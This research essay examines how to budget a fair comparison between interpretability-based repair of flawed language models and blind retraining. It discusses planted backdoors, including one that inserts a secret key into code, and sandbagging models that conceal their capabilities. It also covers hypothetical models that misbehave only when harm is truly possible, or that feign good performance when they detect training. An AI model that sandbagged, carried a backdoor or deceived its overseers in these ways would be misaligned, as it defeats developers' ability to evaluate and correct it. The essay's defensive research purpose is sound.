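# Fair budgets for comparing interpretability-based model repair with blind retraining

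## The comparison and what a fair budget has to settle

Model repair means removing an unwanted behaviour, or flaw, from an existing AI model. The flaw may be a habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes, or a backdoor, which is a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave when a certain phrase appears. Developers usually repair a model by training it further. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, hope instead to repair it by finding what inside the model produces the flaw and changing that.

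An experiment could compare the two approaches by giving the same flawed models to two teams. The diagnosis team studies the models' internals and makes a diagnosis, a claim about what the flaw is, when it appears or what inside the model produces it. It then uses the diagnosis to choose or aim a repair. The retraining team trains the models further without any diagnosis from the internals, which is what "blind retraining" means here. The experimenters then test whether each team's models still misbehave and whether they have lost any other ability. The outcome will depend partly on the methods and partly on the resources each team had, and a fair budget lets an observer distinguish the two effects.

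### What the two sides work with

A neural network computes with a very large set of stored numbers, called weights. When it processes an input, each layer produces a list of intermediate numbers, called activations. Fine-tuning is the main tool on the retraining side. It continues training a finished model on a fairly small set of examples, adjusting the weights to bring the model's outputs closer to what the trainer wants.

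The diagnosis side has tools for reading activations. A linear probe is a classifier that uses a weighted sum of activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a biography describes a woman. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that takes in a list of N activations and rebuilds it from a longer list of M entries, almost all of them zero for any one input. Researchers treat the longer list as a dictionary of the model's concepts. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which gives this description, also warns that the dictionary can be unreliable. It cites an entry that researchers had tied to refusals in chat-formatted text but that failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

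Experimenters plant flaws by training them into a model on purpose, so that they know the right answer in advance. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists better techniques for planting flaws among the reasons interpretability researchers can now test their work against a known ground truth.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) gives a small example of the whole sequence. A language model examined a damaged copy of itself, named one weight matrix as the cause, and repaired the copy by capping the values in that matrix and 19 others. When the researchers applied the parts of the repair separately, they found that the diagnosis was right and most of the changes were unnecessary. Capping the named matrix alone brought accuracy on 200 held-out problems close to that of the undamaged model, while capping only the other 19 left the copy broken.

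Some methods are hard to assign to either side. Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, defines interpretability in *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* as techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation. By that definition, a probe trained and used purely as a classifier doesn't count, even though it reads activations, so the retraining side could reasonably ask to use one. Read strictly, the definition would also exclude a repair in which an AI agent does all the understanding. Since the comparison is meant to test the value of diagnosis, it seems better to allow such agents on the diagnosis side and count their use against its budget.

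### Is a diagnosis worth paying for?

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that retraining a flawed model is expensive and may bring new problems, whereas a developer who knows which components produce the unwanted behaviour can alter only those. It calls such repairs efficient and affordable, though "not yet fully practical". The main reason for doubt, which the paper also reports, is that prompting and fine-tuning often did better than interpretability methods in AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models. Google DeepMind's team likewise says that fine-tuning or better data often suffices, and advises researchers to try the simplest method first.

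Marks himself agrees with much of what the doubters say. If a misbehaviour is easy to elicit and detect without looking inside the model, he expects standard training to fix it and to work better than interpretability. He looks for an advantage for interpretability in cases where developers can't collect the right data or can't judge the outputs. One of his examples is a pneumonia classifier trained on X-rays in which all the sick patients come from one hospital and all the healthy patients from another. The classifier learns to recognise the hospital, and data that would correct it may be very expensive to collect.

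He and his colleagues had built a toy version of that problem to demonstrate their method, SHIFT. The task was to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using training data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. A probe trained on these data learned gender and reached only 63% accuracy on a test set where gender and profession were unrelated, while a probe trained on balanced data reached 93%. In SHIFT, a person inspects the sparse autoencoder entries that most influence the classifier and switches off those they judge irrelevant to the task. With some further fine-tuning, this also brought accuracy to 93%, without any balanced data.

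*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* later described a repair that takes much less work: deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and training a new probe. This gave 93.7% with a probe on layer 1 of the language model, but 86.5% on layer 4, where the original experiment had placed its probe. Whether word deletion ties or trails therefore depends on the choice of layer.

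Marks accepted the criticism but argued that SHIFT still has one advantage, since it can expose a misleading cue nobody has noticed, while word deletion works only for someone who already suspects gender. More generally, he sees two possible lessons when a method loses to a good baseline (the simpler method that a new one has to beat). The task may have been easier than it looked, which would make the earlier success weaker evidence for the method. Or problems on which interpretability wins may be rarer than researchers had thought, which would be worse news for the field.

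### Marks's fair fight

These exchanges are part of a proposal that Marks made in a workshop talk in August 2024 and a post in March 2025. He proposed that interpretability researchers show that their methods beat other methods "in a fair fight" on a task whose goal makes no reference to interpretability, such as making a model more honest rather than finding the circuit behind a behaviour. He worries that insights about a model's internals can be illusory, in which case they should fail when someone tries to use them. Saliency maps, for example, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, looked persuasive until researchers found that they looked equally persuasive for a network with random weights.

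Marks distinguishes three kinds of demonstration. In a *fair fight*, the rival methods have the same access and data as the interpretability method, and the task may be quite artificial. For instance, if a technique for making a model honest uses data about honesty, its rivals include prompting with those data and fine-tuning on them. The standard is the best existing baseline, which the researcher may never have heard of. In a *no-holds-barred* demonstration, the rivals may also ignore the task's restrictions. On the biographies, they could collect or synthesise data that isolate gender, and Marks says that SHIFT would almost certainly lose to that approach. A demonstration *in the wild* uses problems that people meet in practice.

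Benchify, a company that uses language models to write software tests, had a problem of the last sort. Its model kept using regular expressions (compact patterns for searching text), and instructions that stopped this made the model fail to meet other requirements. Adam Karvonen and his colleagues suppressed this behavior with a sparse autoencoder. In a thread included in *All of Sam Marks's Comments + Replies*, other researchers asked about rejection sampling, which means generating several answers and discarding those that break the rule. Karvonen replied that his team had not considered this baseline but he suspected it would do well.

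Marks asks only for fair fights at this stage, which is a sensible way to test whether an insight is real. Fair fights are a weaker guide for a developer deciding how to repair a model, because the developer can gather more data. A budget could account for this by letting the retraining side collect any data it likes and charging it for the collection. Synthetic biographies of male nurses would then cost very little and new X-rays a great deal, which matches the intuition that interpretability has better prospects in the hospital case.

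*The pragmatic interpretability trap* rejects the test itself, arguing that succeeding at a task and understanding a model are separate achievements. That seems right, and it limits what the comparison can decide, because a diagnosis may be true and still use more resources than it saves.

### How an unmatched budget spoils the result

A fair comparison matters because researchers disagree about the value of interpretability. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, looked forward to an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. A month later, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argued that years of effort had failed to provide insight into AI behaviour. Christopher Potts of Stanford replied to such sceptics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the best interpretability techniques can directly improve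 models. A comparison of repair methods should influence both sides, but it won't persuade either if the budgets differ. If interpretability lost, optimists could say the other method had a larger budget, and if it won, sceptics could object that its budget left out years of tool-building.

In related work, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) criticise an earlier benchmark, AuditBench, for a "free-for-all". AuditBench gave a high budget to a tool that questions the model from outside, while the sparse autoencoder contributed results on a fixed set of 50 prompts. Their own benchmark, *Pando*, has more than 720 models with planted decision rules and shows every method the same inputs. They are considering a common budget, but note that someone would have to decide which prompts to spend it on, and a poor strategy for choosing prompts could be mistaken for a poor method.

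No published experiment appears to have fully compared diagnosis-guided repair with blind retraining under matched budgets. *EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent system that diagnoses failures, tests each diagnosis statistically and then attempts a repair. The system improved performance by 1.4 to 10.9 percentage points in all 12 combinations of model family and input type tested. But the baseline was the unchanged model, so the gains could have come from the repair effort alone rather than from the diagnoses. *EvalRx* leaves a comparison of diagnosis-guided and direct repair under matched agent and compute budgets to future work.

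*Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the full comparison. The researchers planted faults in vision models, for example by reversing the colour channels or flipping the stored filters, and had an AI agent inspect the weights and activations, name the fault and edit the weights. They compared the agent with alternatives including repair scripts and fine-tuning on a few hundred labelled images. The agent repaired 123 of 162 faulted models and left all 21 healthy ones alone, whereas fine-tuning often did harm. The agent repaired the model in 115 of the 124 runs where its diagnosis was correct and in none of the 13 where it was wrong.

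Even so, a script that the researchers wrote afterwards, knowing the kinds of fault, repaired 30 of 48 segmentation and detection models, compared with the agent's 33. On five unfamiliar kinds of fault, the agent repaired all 15 models and the script repaired 4. Diagnosis therefore helped most when nobody knew what to look for. How far this applies to blind retraining of language models is unclear. Most of these faults can be exactly reversed, which may not be true of a bad habit learned in training. The agent's limit of 50 calls to the model also can't be converted into a budget for fine-tuning, because fine-tuning relies on gradients (calculations of how to change each weight during training), which the agent was forbidden to use.

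### Twenty-four flawed copies

An invented example will help to make the choices concrete. Suppose a laboratory takes one open-weight model, meaning a model whose developer has published the weights, and makes 24 copies. It plants one flaw in each. The flaws belong to six flaw families of four, where a family shares a kind of behaviour or a way of planting it:

- agreeing with users' mistaken opinions, on a different subject in each copy
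- misbehaving at a trigger phrase
- asserting a false fact
- refusing a kind of harmless request
- relying on an irrelevant cue
- slipping a particular bug into code

The diagnosis side and the retraining side each receive all 24 copies. Neither may access the original model, because restoring its weights would undo every flaw without any diagnosis or training. Only the experimenters keep the original, which they use for scoring.

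They also need a rule for what counts as a repair. Li and colleagues measure recovery:

recovery = (score after repair − score with the flaw) / (score of the flawless model − score with the flaw)

If the flaw lowers a model's score from 80 to 60 and the repair raises it to 76, recovery is 16/20, or 0.8, which is their threshold for a successful repair. Damage elsewhere still has to be checked separately, because a model could stop agreeing with mistaken opinions by refusing every request.

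Experimenters can match the sides in two ways. They can give both sides the same budget and compare how many of the 24 copies each repairs. Or they can set a success threshold, such as 18 repaired copies, and compare the resources each side uses to reach it.

The choice of budget or threshold can change which side wins. Suppose that with 10 GPU-hours per copy (a GPU-hour is one hour on one of the processors used for AI training), the retraining side repairs 14 copies and the diagnosis side repairs 9. With 40 GPU-hours per copy, the retraining side repairs 17 and the diagnosis side repairs 20, so the larger budget reverses the result. If the goal is instead to repair 12 copies, the retraining side needs fewer GPU-hours. If the goal is 18, only the diagnosis side reaches it within 40 GPU-hours per copy.

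A fixed budget suits a developer with a deadline, and a fixed threshold suits one who can't release the model until it meets a standard. But a side may never reach the threshold, so the experimenters must cap the budget anyway and report some results only as "more than the cap". A fixed budget always yields a number, but if both sides repair all 24 copies, that number doesn't show whether one of them could have finished in a tenth of the time. Measuring success at several budgets, up to a cap, would give both measures from the same runs. This takes more resources, but it is probably worthwhile if the result could reverse between 10 and 40 GPU-hours.

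### What has to match

GPU-hours are only part of the budget. Four things need matching: compute, labour, tuning effort and information.

Compute covers the processing that either side uses, including some share of one-time processing such as training a sparse autoencoder that will be used for many models. Labour is the time people must spend reading and judging autoencoder entries for SHIFT, or writing or checking examples for fine-tuning.

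Tuning effort is the number of settings and variants a side tries before submitting a result. It uses compute and labour, but it should be counted separately because the best of fifty attempts will look better than the best of two even when the methods are equally good. The choice of setting can make a large difference. In the word-deletion probe, the results for layers 1 and 4 differed by seven percentage points.

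Information here means what each side learns about the flaw before it starts. The most important question is whether the retraining side may see failing examples, the inputs on which the model misbehaves. If Marks is right that standard training can fix what developers can observe, access to these examples could decide the result in many of the 24 cases. Competitors also learn from practice what sort of flaw experimenters like to plant, so some flaws have to stay hidden until the test.

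## What blind retraining may know and see

In blind retraining, the retraining side cannot look at the model's internals, but it may learn about the flaw from other sources, such as users' complaints or the records of the people who planted it. One experimenter might give it a thousand failing examples with corrections, another might give it only the model, and both could report a test of blind retraining. The two results would mean very different things, so experimenters have to state exactly what each side knows before it starts.

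### Seven levels of information

Suppose one of the laboratory's 24 copies refuses harmless questions about locks. The table lists seven things the laboratory could give either side, roughly in order of how much they help.

| Level | What the side receives |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The model, which may or may not have a flaw |
| Existence | The model and a statement that it has a flaw |
| Description | "This model refuses harmless questions about locks" |
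| Hidden-test score | The share of a secret set of questions that the model answers properly, with a new score for each version the side submits |
| Failing inputs | Fifty questions about locks that the model refuses |
| Corrected examples | The same fifty questions, each with a good answer |
| Cause | The training data that planted the flaw or, for a backdoor, the trigger phrase |

The order is only approximate, because how much each level helps depends on the flaw. Telling a side that a flaw exists is useful only if some of the other models are healthy, like the 21 that Li and colleagues mixed in with their faulted vision models. For the questions about locks, correct outputs add little to the failing inputs, since anyone can write a good answer. For a model that gets hard physics problems wrong, the correct answers may be harder to get than the failing inputs.

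A side that can submit hundreds of versions to a hidden test can use the scores to find a repair without ever seeing a failing input, even though a single score gives it little information.

A trigger phrase can be more useful than any list of examples. If the phrase alone sets off the backdoor, a side can make as many corrected examples as it wants. It adds the phrase to an ordinary prompt to get a failing input, and uses the model's answer to the unaltered prompt as the correct output.

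### What A3 and NEEDLE start with

Some kinds of retraining need no information about the flaw. The simplest is to fine-tune the model on ordinary good examples and hope that the flaw fades. A more aggressive method is latent adversarial training, which Stephen Casper and colleagues proposed in 2024 for failures that developers have not foreseen. It disturbs the model's activations during training to provoke mistakes, and teaches the model to respond well anyway. The retraining side could use this method because it acts on the model's internals without diagnosing the flaw.

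*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that repairs safety failures and needs one failing example to start. The agent forms a hypothesis about why the example made the model fail, changes it in one or two respects, and generates new queries to test each variant. Over ten rounds it produced 50 to 60 hypotheses per flaw, with 20 harmful queries and 20 harmless lookalikes for each, so one example yielded at least a thousand harmful queries. A second agent then fine-tuned the model on a mixture of these queries and general training data, adjusting the mixture and settings over 30 attempts.

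A3 makes diagnoses of a kind, but only from the model's answers, never from its activations, so it counts as retraining under the definition used here. It would be a strong competitor. On an outside benchmark for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users' mistaken opinions, A3 reduced a small open-weight model's sycophancy from 68% to 42%. A second model, which lost its other abilities more easily under fine-tuning, improved much less.

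A3 had slightly more information than the single example. The language model that judged the answers also received a statement of whether each query was harmful and what a good response would look like, which amounts to a description of the desired behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues compared A3 with baselines that had different information. One baseline trained on A3's own queries in random proportions, with settings that the researchers had tuned by hand. Because it used the same examples as A3, comparing the two shows what the agent's choice of mixture and settings adds. Another baseline generated ten times as many prompts as it needed, kept the tenth that drew the worst answers, and trained on corrected versions. On jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) that combined several tricks, the model trained this way still failed on 12.7% of unfamiliar queries, against a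 target of under 5%. The researchers also tried a published set of training data on sycophancy, which did badly both on A3's test queries and on an outside benchmark. A3 had an advantage over these last two baselines on its own test queries because the same agent had generated both its training data and the test, so the outside benchmark is better evidence.

NEEDLE, a method for removing backdoors from language models, assumes the most prior knowledge, since the defender must already know the trigger and how to insert it (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026, *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*). It compares the model's average activations with and without the trigger and treats the difference as the direction that carries the backdoor. It then edits the weights so that the middle and later layers no longer write anything along that direction. Because the backdoor direction overlaps with the directions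 that make the model refuse harmful requests, the edit also protects four of these refusal directions.

The researchers compared NEEDLE, a repair based on the model's internals, with four kinds of fine-tuning. Only one of these, OSFT, also had the trigger. It trains the model on ordinary prompts with the trigger added and the normal answers kept. Averaged over six backdoors, NEEDLE cut the share of triggered prompts that produced the planted response from about 99% to 1.7% on one model and 5.0% on another, while OSFT left it at 29% and 30%. NEEDLE's advantage is less clear when the three planted behaviours are considered separately. The figures below are averages over two models and two triggers.

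| Planted behaviour | Still present after NEEDLE | Still present after OSFT |
|---|---|---|
| Insulting the user | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Refusing a harmless request | 8.4% | 0.5% |
| Putting a secret key into code | 0% | 87.8% |

OSFT removed the insults and refusals more thoroughly than NEEDLE did. Its average is poor only because it did badly on the code backdoor, probably because of the examples it was trained on. That backdoor goes off only when a prompt contains the trigger and also asks for code. Kim and colleagues prepared NEEDLE for it with triggered coding prompts, but they trained OSFT on 100 triggered prompts from a general-purpose collection, few of which can have asked for code. OSFT therefore had the same trigger as NEEDLE but hardly any examples that set off the backdoor. Training it on triggered coding prompts with clean answers would have been a fairer test, and it might well have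 succeeded.

A similar gap affects the comparison of side effects. On the four refusal backdoors, OSFT raised the rate of harmful responses by 12 to 19 percentage points, compared with 2 to 9 for NEEDLE. But NEEDLE's preparation included 200 responses to harmful requests, which indicated what behaviour to preserve, and OSFT had none. NEEDLE also changed ordinary answers the least in all 12 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger, which is harder to attribute to those extra responses. Still, revealing the trigger to both sides is not enough to equalize their information, so experimenters have to match the actual inputs.

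### The argument for sharing failing examples

The argument for letting the retraining side see failing examples runs as follows.

1. Developers usually begin a repair because they have seen the model fail.
2. The diagnosis side often needs failing examples to make its diagnosis.
3. If one side has failing examples, equal information requires that the other side have them too.

Developers usually begin with an observed failure. A3's starting example, for instance, is meant to come from software that probes models for misbehaviour. But there are important exceptions. A backdoor may go unnoticed because nobody has come across its trigger. The pneumonia classifier that recognises hospitals looks accurate on all the X-rays its developers have. If a model deliberately does badly on a test, its developers can't tell from the low score whether it lacks the ability. Among the 24 copies, users would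 soon notice one that refuses harmless requests, but they might never notice one that relies on an irrelevant cue.

Whether diagnosis needs failing examples depends on the method. NEEDLE needs triggered prompts to estimate a backdoor's direction. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT, which instead works from the biased training data alone.

The premise that both sides should have equal information seems right, and Marks builds it into his definition of a fair fight. It means that if the diagnosis side uses ten failing examples, the retraining side should get the same ten, but it gives no reason to provide any if the diagnosis side uses none. Failing examples should therefore go to both sides or to neither, and choosing between those options requires a separate argument.

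### The argument for withholding them

One argument for giving neither side examples of the flaw is that finding them is the hardest part of the work. From fifty refused questions about locks, a developer can quickly see what the flaw is and when it appears, and then only has to train the model on better answers. By Marks's heuristic, that standard training can fix what developers can observe, blind retraining should win such a comparison. Supplying the examples would therefore mostly test how well fine-tuning works once someone else has found them.

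Marks also describes flaws for which giving blind retraining examples would be unrealistic, because no developer could obtain them. One is a model that behaves well until it sees evidence, almost impossible to fake, that it has a real opportunity to do harm. Developers could not construct a failing input for it. Another is a model that reports what it thinks its overseers believe instead of what it believes itself. Developers could collect plenty of inputs on which the two differ, but they couldn't tell which belief the model was reporting, so they couldn't identify the correct outputs.

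When Marks made this case in an online discussion, another participant doubted that such situations would arise in practice if developers put as much effort into creating data as they would otherwise put into interpretability. The argument for withholding examples is stronger the harder they are to get, and the two disagree about how hard that is. An experiment can measure how much effort it takes to find examples of the flaws it studies, though it can't settle what future flaws will be like.

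The heuristic can also be tested. If it is right, a few corrected examples should be enough to remove even a flaw that is hard to detect.

### One correct demonstration

The UK AI Security Institute ran a game with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic that comes close to such a test. The game concerned sandbagging, in which a model conceals how capable it is. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse on certain tests than they could have (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). Another team tried to identify those two in a limited number of hours.

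In the game's second phase, the testers could train the models. For each model and task, they fine-tuned the model repeatedly on one correct solution from a stronger model, then measured whether its score on that kind of task rose. One of the two sandbagging models underperformed on many kinds of task. Training it on one demonstration per task raised its performance on each above the level it reached when the experimenters switched the underperformance off.

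The other sandbagging model underperformed only on computer-security exercises. The testers ran out of time before they could train on those exercises, and they missed the sandbagging. After the game, the researchers found that training the model on one correct demonstration raised its score on them by about 35 percentage points.

Demonstrations from other tasks were far less dependable. A solved reasoning problem raised the narrow underperformer's reasoning score by 7 points but did not improve its security score. The broad underperformer usually did improve with such demonstrations. A solved science question raised its security score by 17 points and its noughts and crosses score by 41, but a solved game of noughts and crosses hardly changed its other scores. The testers also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, hoping this would release hidden abilities, but no model improved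 and most scores fell.

This supports Marks's heuristic and also shows its limits. The testers needed a correct solution to the right kind of task, but they did not need to know how either model underperformed, or even that it did. With five tasks, they could in principle try every one. If the flaw could be in any of a thousand tasks, diagnosing which task it was could save nearly all of the work, even if the repair was then made by fine-tuning.

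The method also improved models that had no flaw to repair. One of them gained 10 points on a hard science test. The narrow underperformer gained 35 points on security, but switching off its underperformance raised that score by only 13. If we treat the unlocked model as flawless, recovery is 35/13, or about 2.7, whereas a perfect repair would score 1. Much of the gain must have been ordinary improvement at the task. Experimenters who compare repairs should therefore put a model without the flaw through the same training, to see how much of each gain is related to the flaw.

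Taylor and colleagues are cautious about their result, partly because they trained the underperformance into the models directly. A model that underperforms in pursuit of some goal of its own might be harder to restore. For example, it might perform well whenever it detects signs that it is in training and still underperform elsewhere. Both underperforming models came from the same original model. All the tasks had clear right answers, whereas for open-ended research nobody may be able to supply a correct demonstration. Nobody in the game used a diagnosis based on a model's internals to repair it, so the result covers only the retraining half of the comparison.

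### SHIFT and the missing male nurses

In the task of telling professors from nurses, corrected examples are easy to find, but neither SHIFT nor the methods compared with it were allowed to train on them. Marks and colleagues called the biased biographies the ambiguous set and kept a balanced set, with equal numbers of men and women in both professions, for testing. The balanced set includes failing examples such as male nurses, whom the biased classifier takes for professors.

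The effect of the bias is clearest in the group on which the classifier does worst, where training on the ambiguous set gave an accuracy of only 24%. SHIFT identified 67 sparse autoencoder entries that influenced the classifier, and a person read the text that activated each entry and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. Switching those 55 off raised the group's accuracy to 76%. Retraining the classifier on the same biased biographies then raised it to 89%.

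The rival method was a concept bottleneck, which restricts a classifier to a short list of human-chosen concepts. The researchers picked 20 words connected with the two professions, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and measured how close the language model's representation of each biography was to its representation of each word. They trained a classifier on those 20 numbers alone. Its accuracy was 68% in the worst group and 83% overall, compared with 93% overall for SHIFT with retraining.

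The two methods were fairly matched on information, since both had the same labelled biographies and relied on a person's sense of what matters to a profession. But the concept bottleneck also uses the model's internal representations, and Marks has called it arguably an interpretability technique. The original comparison therefore had no strong competitor from the retraining side. The usual methods for removing a misleading cue need at least some examples in which the cue points to the wrong answer, and the task ruled those out.

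Word deletion, the later baseline, also needs no such examples. In the table's terms, however, it starts with a description of the flaw, while SHIFT does not.

Whether that is unfair depends on what SHIFT is supposed to show. Marks has defended its ability to expose a cue that nobody has noticed, but he has also said that discovery isn't the main attraction and that he isn't sure interpretability is useful for it. He was more impressed by its ability to remove a known cue without labelled data that isolate it. If that is the claim, both sides should have a description of the cue, and word deletion is a fair comparison. If the claim is about discovery, the retraining side should start without the description, though it could presumably find the cue by reading a few dozen biographies and noticing that all the nurses were women.

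If the retraining side could collect any data, it would gain only a little accuracy. The classifier that Marks and colleagues trained on balanced biographies matched SHIFT with retraining in overall accuracy and beat it by three points in the worst group, reaching 92%. The main advantage of unrestricted data would be that nobody would have to train sparse autoencoders or read through 67 entries.

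The researchers also tried using the balanced set, instead of a person's judgement, to choose which entries to switch off. They picked the 55 that contributed most to recognising gender. Before retraining, overall accuracy was about 88%, the same as with human judgement, but accuracy in the worst group was 63% instead of 76%. So the labelled examples that would have made retraining easy did not improve SHIFT's results. The choice of information level can therefore favour one side even when both get the same information. That alone doesn't make the comparison unfair, because making good use of examples is one of the things a repair method is for.

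### How examples leak in through validation

A side can also learn from examples it never trains on. Developers usually try several settings, such as different learning rates, and keep the version that scores best on a validation set (examples reserved for this choice). If the validation set contains failing examples, selecting a version this way brings information about the flaw into the repaired model.

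*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) measures how large this effect can be. It studies classifiers that learn from several sources of images and must then classify images from a new source, much as a repaired model must handle unfamiliar prompts. For each of nine training methods, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings. They then chose among the 20 versions in several ways, including by accuracy on validation images from the training sources and by accuracy on images from the test source.

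One of their tasks used coloured handwritten digits, with colour as a misleading cue. When the researchers used images from the training sources to choose settings, ordinary training reached 52.0% accuracy on the unfamiliar test source. Invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for features that work the same way in every source, reached 51.8%. When they used images from the test source instead, ordinary training rose to 58.5% and invariant risk minimisation to 70.2%, a lead of almost 12 points.

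No test image had entered the training data, and picking one version out of 20 conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information. Yet this was enough to change the conclusion about which method handles a misleading cue better. Across all seven image collections the effect was smaller, but invariant risk minimisation still went from one point behind ordinary training to slightly ahead.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. They regard selection on test data as invalid for benchmarking, and say that researchers who use it anyway should disclose it and limit it. In their own experiments, they allowed 20 queries per method and scored only the final version from each training run. They also mention adding random noise to each reported score, which makes it harder to learn about the test data from repeated queries.

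A later paper, *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023), treats the difference between the two ways of choosing as a measure of possible leakage. For the coloured digits, that would be 18.4 points for invariant risk minimisation and 6.5 for ordinary training. The paper also suggests testing on several unfamiliar sources at once, because it is harder to find settings that happen to suit all of them. The laboratory's experiment could likewise require each side to use one combination of settings for all four copies in a flaw family.

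Repair studies can have the same problem. In the sandbagging game, the testers kept whichever stage of training gave the largest improvement on the evaluation itself, so some of the improvement may reflect that choice. Marks and colleagues adjusted one step of their concept bottleneck baseline because the change improved its performance. If they measured that improvement on the balanced set, the baseline benefited somewhat from labels that the task was supposed to withhold. A3 mostly avoids this problem. It also used a validation set to choose among its 30 attempts, but it had generated that set from its single starting example, so the choice added little information that the agent had not found itself.

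### Examples that a side finds for itself

A3's thousand queries differ from a thousand that the laboratory hands over, because the agent had to generate them, run the model on them and have another model judge the answers. Examples that a side is given belong to its information level, and examples that it finds belong to its budget. Confusing the two would either hide work that a side did or forbid a legitimate method.

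The cost of finding examples can be estimated. If a model fails on a share p of the prompts that a side tries, and each prompt costs c to run and judge, then finding k failing examples costs on average

cost = k × c / p

Suppose each prompt costs a tenth of a cent and a side wants 50 examples of the model failing. If the model fails on one prompt in 500, the side needs about 25,000 random prompts, which cost $25. If the flaw is a backdoor triggered by one prompt in 100 million, the side needs about 5 billion, which cost $5 million. A good search will need fewer prompts than random sampling, especially once it has found a first example to vary, as A3 does. But the difference in cost between the two flaws is so large that a better search will often not close it.

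The dispute about sharing examples therefore matters mainly for rare failures. Either side could buy examples of a common failure for a few dollars. But if the laboratory gives away examples of a rare one, they may be worth more than the rest of the budget, and leaving them out of the accounts would be misleading.

A reasonable rule is to give both sides the same starting information, let each look for more, and count the search against its budget. Each side should keep what it finds to itself. Suppose the diagnosis side notices an autoencoder feature for locks, writes some questions about locks, discovers that the model refuses them, and fine-tunes it on better answers. The repair itself is ordinary training, but the diagnosis led to the examples. Giving them to the retraining side would also give it the benefit of the diagnosis, which the experiment is meant to measure.

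The starting information should resemble what a developer would have. For the copies that refuse harmless requests or agree with mistaken opinions, the laboratory might give each side five failing inputs, as if from users' complaints. For the copies with trigger phrases or irrelevant cues, it might say only that a flaw exists. The laboratory could usefully repeat some of the repairs with a different amount of starting information, using new teams or fresh AI agents because people who have seen the failing inputs can't forget them. If the retraining side wins with five failing inputs and loses without them, the experimenters will learn that the diagnosis was about as useful as those five inputs, and can then ask how much effort it would have taken to find them.

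## Counting the compute spent on diagnosis

Finding examples is only part of the compute to be counted. Retraining uses most of its compute on the model under repair, so its total is fairly easy to calculate. Diagnosis may also depend on tools that someone trained months earlier, perhaps for another purpose. How much of that earlier compute is counted toward diagnosis can determine which method appears to use less.

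### What belongs on each side's bill

Both sides have costs of the same seven kinds, though they buy different things.

| Cost | Diagnosis side | Retraining side |
|---|---|---|
| Building tools | Training sparse autoencoders or probes | Building a training pipeline, general training data and reward models |
| Storage | Activations saved for training the tools | Training data and saved versions of the model |
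| Running the flawed model | Recording activations, testing hypotheses | Searching for failing examples |
| Calls to other models | Describing autoencoder entries, running investigating agents | Writing corrected answers, judging outputs |
| Failed attempts | Discarded tools, wrong diagnoses, repairs that didn't work | Discarded data and training runs |
| The repair itself | Editing weights, or fine-tuning on chosen examples | Fine-tuning |
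| Checking the repair | Testing for the flaw and for damage elsewhere | The same |

A reward model scores another model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. It belongs with the tools because a developer can use it again for the next repair. The first two rows are mostly fixed costs, which a side incurs once and can spread over many models. The other rows are mostly marginal costs, which recur with each model. The laboratory should cover the final test, since it serves both sides, and count the checks each side runs along the way against that side's budget.

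Those checks can take a lot of compute. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a project that used about 84 hours on an H100, an Nvidia AI processor, to train 16 sparse autoencoders, then 500 to 650 hours to evaluate versions saved during training. That ratio is unusually high because the project was about evaluation. In *C²R* (2026), which tests a new way of training sparse autoencoders, a full evaluation of one autoencoder took about one GPU-hour, while all the training took 300.

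The compute spent on failed attempts is the hardest to find in published work. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), a study of tools closely related to sparse autoencoders, reports 1,000 to 1,200 GPU-hours for the experiments it presents and leaves out the exploratory runs. The benchmark study also lists only some of its runs, but it estimates that the whole project used two to three times their compute. Language model developers report compute in much the same way. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists training stages that add up to about 53,000 GPU-hours for the released model, but the list excludes tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches.

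Anyone relying on published figures would therefore underestimate the compute used for both interpretability-based repair and blind retraining, probably by different factors. The laboratory can avoid this by logging every job from the first day, including those that produce nothing useful.

### What each unit leaves out

The log needs a unit. The usual candidates are floating-point operations, accelerator hours, tokens and dollars.

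A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Counting operations gives a measure that doesn't depend on the hardware or its price, and researchers can estimate it in advance. By a common rule of thumb, running a language model takes about two operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), and training it takes about six. Suppose the diagnosis side runs a model over 8 billion tokens to record its activations, and the retraining side fine-tunes the same model on 10 million tokens. The ratio of operations is

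(2 × 8 billion) / (6 × 10 million) ≈ 270

so recording the activations once takes as much arithmetic as about 270 such fine-tuning runs.

A count of operations leaves out storage and idle hardware. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that a well-optimised job for training a large autoencoder used about 51% of the arithmetic its chips could theoretically perform. Because autoencoders are small networks with big inputs, training one on a model with 9 billion weights meant reading more than a gibibyte of activations from disk every second to keep the chips busy. A team with slower disks would perform the same number of operations but pay for more hours of chip time.

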